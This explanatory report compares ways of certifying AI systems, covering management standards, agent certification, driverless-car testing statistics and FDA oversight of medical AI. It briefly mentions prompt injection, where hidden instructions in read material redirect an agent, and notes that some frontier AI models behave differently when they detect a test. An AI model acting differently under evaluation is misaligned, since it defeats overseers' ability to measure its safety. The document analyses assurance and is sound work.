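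| Requirement in Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | Required |
| Design, verification and validation | General process, with controls the company selects | Required for each AI system |
| Data management | Controls the company selects | Required procedures |
| Monitoring after sale | Review of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each AI system |
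| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | Required |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | No equivalent | Required |

Suppose an update causes the hiring software to reject nearly every applicant over 50. A provider that follows EN 18286 needs a procedure for reporting such an incident to the authorities. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains a control on telling users about incidents, but a company can justify leaving it out. Even if the company applies the control, it covers telling the employer rather than a regulator, and the rejected applicants might never find out.

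ISO/IEC 42001 suits providers without high-risk systems better than EN 18286 does. Naderi and colleagues reviewed EN 18286 clause by clause for such providers and judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of it, that another 37% needed reinterpretation, and that the remaining 16% lost its meaning without the Act's high-risk duties. ISO/IEC 42001 does not depend on any particular law, so a company can use the same certificate in Europe, India and the United States.

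### The case for and against management certificates

One of the main arguments for certifying management is that the same requirements can apply to very different AI systems. A test for hiring bias can't be used on a chatbot that gives tax advice, but the hiring software and the chatbot both need somebody to assess risks, handle complaints and decide when to withdraw a faulty version. An auditor may also find a danger to applicants that no test of the software would reveal, such as nobody at the hiring company being responsible for complaints.

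Management certificates also stay relevant after a model update, as long as the company keeps following the certified testing procedure, whereas a test result describes only one version. This is also their main weakness, since a certificate stays valid even if an update makes the software worse. A company with a poor bias test can follow its procedure perfectly and still release a discriminatory product.

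Papakonstantinou and colleagues object to assessments that stop at a model's outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, because good outputs do not guarantee good effects on people. A management certificate is further removed from those effects, because its auditors need not measure even the outputs. The paper also argues that internal governance is fragile. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions.

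Yearly surveillance audits partly address this last objection, because an auditor who returns to find the safety team gone can demand an explanation. But the company could assign the same duties to fewer people and keep its certificate. No one knows how often certified companies do this. Researchers have compared certified and uncertified firms under older management standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for such a comparison to reveal much. For now, the certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has someone in charge of AI risks, but weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

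### Schemes that test the system

Certifiers have begun to sell services that examine the product more closely. BSI launched three in October 2026, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). One provides the outside assessment that the AI Act can require for biometric systems. Another tests large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, that companies have adapted for their own use. BSI describes this as independent testing against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. The third still assesses a process, namely how a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product.

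For the hiring company, the language model assessment would add evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide, because someone outside the company would run the software and measure what it does. A buyer would need to know which criteria and pass marks BSI applied and which version of the software it tested. The result could also go out of date when the software is next updated.

AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents, is meant to keep up with updates through repeated testing. Agents are AI systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the scheme in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Independent auditors examine a vendor's policies and safeguards once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. According to the certification firm LRQA, each quarter's testing includes thousands of simulated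 attacks. Some of these use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but sees gaps in its scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A company could certify a simple agent that answers questions and advertise the certificate alongside another agent that moves money. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

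Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because insurance claims on certified agents would cost them money.

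The founders' argument has some force, since few certifiers lose money directly when a certified product fails. But the strength of the incentive depends on the share of losses that AIUC bears itself, and it covers only harm that leads to a claim. If an AI agent wrongly rejects job applicants who never learn why, AIUC loses nothing. AIUC may also gain less from being strict while the scheme is new and needs customers.

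### Why the UK began with the auditors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) addresses customers' inability to tell whether an assurance firm is good. The government counted more than 524 companies in the UK market but described the quality of their services as unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

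The roadmap compares three remedies. The government could support professional certification or registration for individual assessors, certify particular processes such as bias audits, or rely on accreditation of assurance firms. The government chose to start with individuals. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and help develop a skills framework. It would then work towards a certification or registration scheme, possibly beginning with auditors. The government left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

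The roadmap gave several reasons for not starting with processes or firms. Certifying a bias audit could imply that experts agree on how to do one, when best practice is still emerging, and could make it harder for firms to change their methods later. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cited a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms also requires standards to judge them against, and few existed.

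This order makes sense if the methods really are immature, because a skilled assessor can adapt when they change. But training assessors does not settle what they should measure, such as which fairness metric to apply to hiring software. The consortium has since divided the work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on professionalisation, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute are central to the work on measurement.

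## Driverless cars and the problem of proving a low crash rate

A developer can test a driverless car for years without learning whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do, because Americans drive about 92 million miles for each road death. This difficulty arises even though driverless cars ought to be among the easiest AI systems to certify. Hardly anyone disputes that they should injure and kill as few people as possible, whereas assessors can disagree about which fairness metric suits hiring software. Police forces have also recorded human crashes for decades, which gives driverless cars a benchmark that most AI systems lack.

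### Permission to drive

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The manufacturer runs and pays for its own tests, then declares that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal body approves the car before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that the federal standards did not address automated driving, so a driverless car could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

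Some states fill this gap with permits. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and companies also need approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

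The European Union uses type approval, in which a national authority approves a model before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer pays a designated testing body, called a technical service, to examine the model, and then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. In 2022, the EU extended type approval to fully driverless cars, at first only for models built in small numbers.

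A new UN regulation could make such approvals valid in many more countries. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the UN's forum on vehicle rules voted in June 2026 for identical requirements under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Countries that apply the regulation under the 1958 treaty will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 treaty's members of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The EU can then include it in its own type approval, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU legislation, as the European Commission (2025) explains.

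The UN rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor its cars after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They do not set a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The approving authority therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence supports the claim that the car is safe, which takes more expertise than checking a braking distance.

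The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a step after type approval, in which the government decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. A named company then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

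These routes also treat software updates differently. An American company can change how its cars drive without asking NHTSA. Under type approval, the manufacturer must tell the authority when an update affects something the approval covered, and may need to extend the approval. UK regulators can vary or suspend an authorisation if a car stops meeting the test for self-driving.

### Three standards and a safety case

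Engineers rely on three main standards when preparing evidence for a driverless car. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. Higher ratings require more rigorous design and testing. For example, if a camera cable could come loose, the developer might add a second camera and a check that detects the lost signal. The control rating is hard to apply to driverless cars because there may be nobody on board who can take the wheel.

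ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a pedestrian carrying a large mirror for an empty street. Many of the most worrying failures of machine learning are of this kind, since a trained model can give a wrong answer without any fault in its hardware or code. Developers following the standard look for situations that their design handles badly, including ones they had not thought of, and try to reduce the danger from each. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

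UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety of the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The standard lists topics that the argument must address, from sensors to maintenance, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

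A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. The broad claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers on a city's freeways without a driver. One branch would support the claim that the car stays out of lanes closed for construction. The table gives an invented version of that branch.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
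|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closed lane | Tests on recorded and staged closures | Road crews place cones in a pattern absent from the tests |
| It slows and leaves safely if unsure | Simulations and track tests | The car is confident but wrong, so it never slows |
| Staff learn of closures the car has missed | Records from remote assistance and road crews | The information arrives after other cars have entered |

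An assessor would check the evidence in each row and whether the three claims together support the conclusion. A good safety case makes its assumptions easy to challenge. But the format can also make a weak argument look rigorous, especially if the company that needs the permit wrote the case and the assessor has no independent data.

### How many miles are enough

Statistics can replace part of this judgement with a calculation. Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing on each mile, independently of every other mile. Its probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A more dangerous car is less likely to do so.

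The tester chooses a small number α as the acceptable risk of passing a car that is too dangerous, and then drives far enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

In this zero-failure bound, 95% confidence means α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. The car therefore has to drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate.

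In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover. For reported injuries, which were about 70 times as common, the formula gives just under 4 million miles.

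California's testing requirement is small compared with these figures. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the bound implies with 95% confidence only that it crashes less than about once every 16,700 miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car that crashes 30 times as often as a human driver could therefore pass the test. The mileage alone establishes little, though the test may still expose an obviously incompetent car and the DMV can consider other evidence.

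The 95% confidence level means that a car whose death rate matches or exceeds that of human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safer than a human driver.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **Independent trials.** A thousand trips down the same quiet street provide less evidence than a thousand trips on different roads. A hidden software flaw can also affect every car in the fleet on the same foggy morning.
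- **The same conditions as in use.** Miles in sunny Phoenix do not establish how a car handles snow. (Some frontier AI models break this assumption in another way, by behaving differently when they detect a test.)
- **An unchanged system.** Strictly, a new software version starts again from zero miles. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to complete the RAND test, and its developer would have to leave the software alone throughout.

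Developers could reasonably object that the last assumption is too strict, because most updates change only a small part of the software, and discarding hundreds of millions of miles after a minor change would waste good evidence. But to keep counting those miles, a developer has to argue that the change did not introduce a new danger, and the mileage itself cannot establish that.

### When a failure occurs

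The zero-failure bound no longer applies once someone dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock give a more general formula that adds up the probabilities of 0 through k failures. The tester needs enough miles for that total to fall to α. With one death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two, to about 578 million.

The tester has to fix the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles, records one death, and then extends the test to 435 million. A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have two chances to pass, which would raise its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the company kept extending the test after each death, the probability would rise further.

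Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with around 96 deaths. The same fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

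Bayesian statistics could reduce the road testing needed by combining road miles with earlier evidence, such as simulations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a cautious version of this approach. Before road testing, assessors state how confident they are that the car has met its engineering goal. They also state the lowest failure rate they consider feasible, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The method then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs to calculate how many miles the car needs after k failures.

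The shortcut helps only if the earlier confidence is justified, which again depends on judging the developer's simulations. Even then, it may not help enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reworked a RAND example in which the goal was a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The RAND method required about 5 billion miles, and the paper assumed 43 deaths over that distance. Both the classical and Bayesian methods still required a prohibitive number of miles.

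### Certifying an emergency brake by sampling

Testers can produce images much faster than they can log miles of driving. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks based on tests with large numbers of slightly altered inputs. Its example is automatic emergency braking, in which a camera system must detect a pedestrian in time to stop the car.

Their procedure separates the decision about acceptable risk from the testing. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and defines the range of conditions the certificate will cover. The developer then runs the tests. The authority has to state its limit publicly, whereas most of the AI Act's requirements leave words such as "appropriate" for the provider to interpret.

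Levy and Perl borrow their limit for the braking system, one failure per billion operating hours, from aircraft certification. They divide this allowance among three sources of failure (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor), weighted by how often each occurs. The tester collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many altered copies of each, for example by adding glare.

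For each copy, the tester records the network's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester can estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer without observing it do so. The tester averages the estimates across images and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit.

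Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept. They did not test a real braking system, and they report no failure rate. Their main evidence for the method comes from small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where its estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes. These results are encouraging for ordinary error rates but provide little evidence of accuracy at one in a billion.

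The numbers in the example are also hard to reconcile. For a margin of t at confidence 1 − α, Hoeffding's inequality requires about ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence therefore requires about 2.3 billion billion images. The zero-failure bound would require about 4.6 billion independent trials for the same limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe systems, but at this limit it seems to rule out certification. The limit is also set per hour of driving, while the test measures errors per image, and an error on one image does not necessarily cause a crash.

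The sample has a more basic gap because it includes only pedestrians the network already detects. If the network misses people in wheelchairs even in perfect light, their images never enter the calculation. Such a certificate could show that glare rarely turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but an assessor would still need to know how often the network is correct without glare.

Levy and Perl say the developer must certify the system again whenever the developer makes a material update or the operating conditions change. The test is automatic and needs no access to the network's internal workings, so an outside assessor could repeat it against the same limit. If a car meets weather outside the certified range, an onboard monitor should trigger a safe stop. Someone still has to decide which updates are material, and the developer will usually know the most about them.

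### Waymo's crash record

Companies now have enough driverless miles to study what happened on real roads. The largest American record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance. It also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

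Waymo's staff chose the comparison, so its details matter. The human figures come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

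The choice of baseline matters more in some cities than in others. Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reported reductions are 71% and 90%. The higher San Francisco benchmark may fairly reflect how dangerous the city's center is, but the headline percentage depends heavily on how Waymo models human driving there.

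An independent study supports the main result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

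Their human rate for San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They covered a wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo's most minor crashes. They found a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco. Two teams with very different baselines both found a large reduction, which is stronger evidence than either percentage alone.

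The IIHS study also has limits. It covers 64 Waymo crashes, relies on subjective readings of sometimes vague reports, and uses mileage data from Waymo. There were too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's larger analysis also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags work in empty cars too.

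Neither study shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's test required one unchanged system and no deaths, and its benchmark included freeways. Waymo pools data from many versions of its software and acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but not certain, because a rare type of failure could be unusually deadly.

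Beating the average driver is also a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. The UK's "careful and competent" driver would be a tougher comparison, but no one records how many miles such drivers cover. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

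### Freeways, recalls and the fall of Cruise

Events on California's freeways in November 2026 showed the limits of that scale. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the decision followed repeated incidents in work zones and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year.

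The ban is consistent with the crash figures because both analyses excluded freeways. Injury crash counts also leave out a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone, even if it nearly killed a road worker. Regulators need reports of such near misses because waiting for enough deaths to establish a rate would defeat the purpose of regulation.

Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet. The American system uses recalls to correct problems after sale. For a robotaxi, a recall often means a software update for the whole fleet, which can remove a danger from every car within days. But the updated system differs slightly from the one that built up the safety record.

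The fate of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how much this system depends on honest reporting. The California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo on the same day. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, so the failure was closer to the hazards that ISO 21448 covers than to a broken part.

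The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Regulators might have had an earlier warning from a crash rate, but outsiders could not calculate a reliable one. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo. They could not calculate a comparable rate for Cruise because only Waymo published suitable mileage data, which it did voluntarily. They recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month, location and whether a human was supervising.

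## Medical AI, validated before sale and after updates

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell AI for reading medical scans. The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, with some important exceptions. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA's permission is a regulator's decision, not a certificate, but hospitals rely on it in much the same way because few can test every product themselves.

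### Three routes to market

FDA places devices in three classes according to risk. Most AI devices so far are in the middle class, and most reached the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law. This route requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). FDA compares the two products' intended use, technology and test performance.

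Suppose a company develops software that flags suspected blood clots in chest scans. It can name an earlier clot detector as the predicate and test its own software on stored scans that experts have labelled. If the software performs about as well as the earlier detector, FDA can clear it. The company does not usually have to test it on new patients or show that the earlier detector helped patients. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 devices cleared this way, 96% of the AI devices then on the list.

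If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification. It must show, often with a clinical study, that the product is safe and effective in its own right. FDA creates a new device type and sets "special controls" for it, such as performance tests. Later products of the same type can use the first one as a predicate and take the 510(k) route.

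The first product's evidence therefore matters for all its successors. Lunde (2026) warns in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. A fifth clot detector may resemble the fourth, which resembled the third, even though nobody has shown that any of them improved treatment.

High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Few AI devices have taken this route.

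On all three routes, the manufacturer runs and pays for the tests, and FDA reviews the results. The manufacturer also pays FDA a fee, but it cannot go to a more lenient regulator instead, whereas a European manufacturer can choose among notified bodies. About half of AI devices qualify for review by an accredited outside organisation, though FDA still makes the final decision. Manufacturers must also follow FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated ISO 13485, the management system standard for medical devices. Following ISO 13485, like following ISO/IEC 42001, does not establish that a particular product works.

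### Accurate on test data, useful for patients

Analytical validation shows that a device's output is accurate on test data. For this, the company would compare the clot detector's flags with experts' labels on stored scans. Clinical validation shows that the output is accurate and useful for the patients the device is meant for. The company would have to test whether the detector works at hospitals with other scanners and other kinds of patients, and whether doctors who receive its alerts treat clots sooner.

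Even a detector that keeps its accuracy can become much less useful when it moves to a new group of patients. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a clot that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a clot that it leaves alone. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, which is how common clots are among the scans:

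correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this formula to an imaginary detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, for 1,000 scans in each setting.

| Setting | Scans with a clot | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with clots | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
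| Emergency patients with suspicious symptoms | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Routine scans for other reasons | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Developers have good reason to fill test sets with positive cases, since they would otherwise need a very large number of scans to measure sensitivity. But a hospital that runs the detector on routine scans would get 11 false alarms for every correct one, and its doctors might start to ignore all the alarms. The detector could do even worse than that, because clots that nobody suspected may be smaller and harder to see.

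Public evidence of clinical validation is thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices on the FDA's list. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies looked back at existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate data for men and women.

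Lunde searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices on the market by December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Judging every device by this standard is somewhat harsh, because software that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a trial that counts deaths. The standard is fairer for the clot detector, whose main selling point would be that patients get treated sooner.

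### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals showed the risk of skipping independent clinical validation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that scored each patient's risk from those records.

Epic's model had no FDA clearance. In 2016, Congress had excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from FDA's authority. One condition was that doctors could independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Doctors had little chance of doing this with Epic's model because it was proprietary, but FDA had not yet finalised its guidance on which software the exclusion covered.

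Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic's documents had reported 76% to 83%.

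Low prevalence explains only part of this. If half the patients had had sepsis, about two-thirds of the alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, but the model would still have missed 67% of the cases. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by their doctors.

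Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. That may be fair, and the study covered only one hospital. But if each hospital has to tune the model, each also has to validate it, and a vendor's figure cannot replace that validation.

In September 2022, the FDA's final guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a medical device. A month later, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. In April 2024, the FDA authorised another company's AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. The agency has since loosened its approach in some areas, and the Congressional Research Service describes its latest guidance on decision-support and wellness software as "somewhat deregulatory".

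### Updates agreed in advance

Regulation is also harder when hospitals retrain a model on their own data, because FDA traditionally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k) or, for an approved high-risk device, a supplement to the approval. A company that wanted to retrain its clot detector every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA.

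Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The agency set out what a plan for AI should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade FDA that its own approach meets the law. For the clot detector, with invented figures, the process could run as follows:

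1. **The company describes the planned changes.** It intends to retrain the software on scans from two more brands of scanner, in order to raise specificity from 90% to 93%.
2. **It writes a protocol for making and testing them.** The protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It also sets acceptance limits in advance. Sensitivity must stay at 90% or more overall, for example, and at 87% or more for every brand of scanner.
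3. **It assesses the impact.** Retraining could make the detector better on the new scanners but worse on the old ones, so the company explains how the separate limit for each brand would reveal this.
4. **It follows the plan after FDA has authorised it.** If a retrained version meets every limit, the company can release it without asking FDA again. If the version fails, the company has to keep the old one or try again.

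Changes outside the plan still need FDA review if they would have needed it without the plan, as Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The company could not use this plan to start detecting tumours, and it would generally need a new submission to relax its own acceptance limits. The law also prevents a gradual decline through updated predicates, because a competitor may compare its product only with the version FDA originally authorised, not one the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

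FDA's arrangement is more demanding than the AI Act's exemption for changes that a provider determined in advance, at least as that exemption applies to the many hiring tools whose providers assess themselves. FDA, an outside regulator, agrees to the limits before the company knows whether it can meet them. But the company still runs the tests, and FDA does not check each result before release.

Repeated attempts can also undermine an acceptance limit. Suppose a retrained version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Extending a driverless car's test after each death creates the same statistical problem. The company can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and keeping a fresh set of scans for the final test, and reviewers should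 insist on both.

A change plan also doesn't cover shifts in how hospitals use the detector, such as starting to use it on routine scans. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers managing a device over its whole life. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists it among the agency's main AI documents. In September 2025, FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

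### What recalls reveal

Recalls are one way to check whether devices with better evidence at clearance cause fewer problems later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

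Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one underlying fault could appear several times. A few devices with many recalls can also have a large effect on the 43%. Counted by device, 3.4% had their first recall within a year.

The researchers sorted devices by whether FDA's public summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data, or no validation. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Being made by a publicly traded company was more strongly associated with recall, with 5.9 times the odds.

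Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. But these companies may also sell more devices and have more staff looking for faults, both of which would produce more recalls even if their products were no worse. The findings on validation are open to similar doubt, because a summary can leave out a study that the company did, and companies that skip clinical studies may differ from others in many ways.

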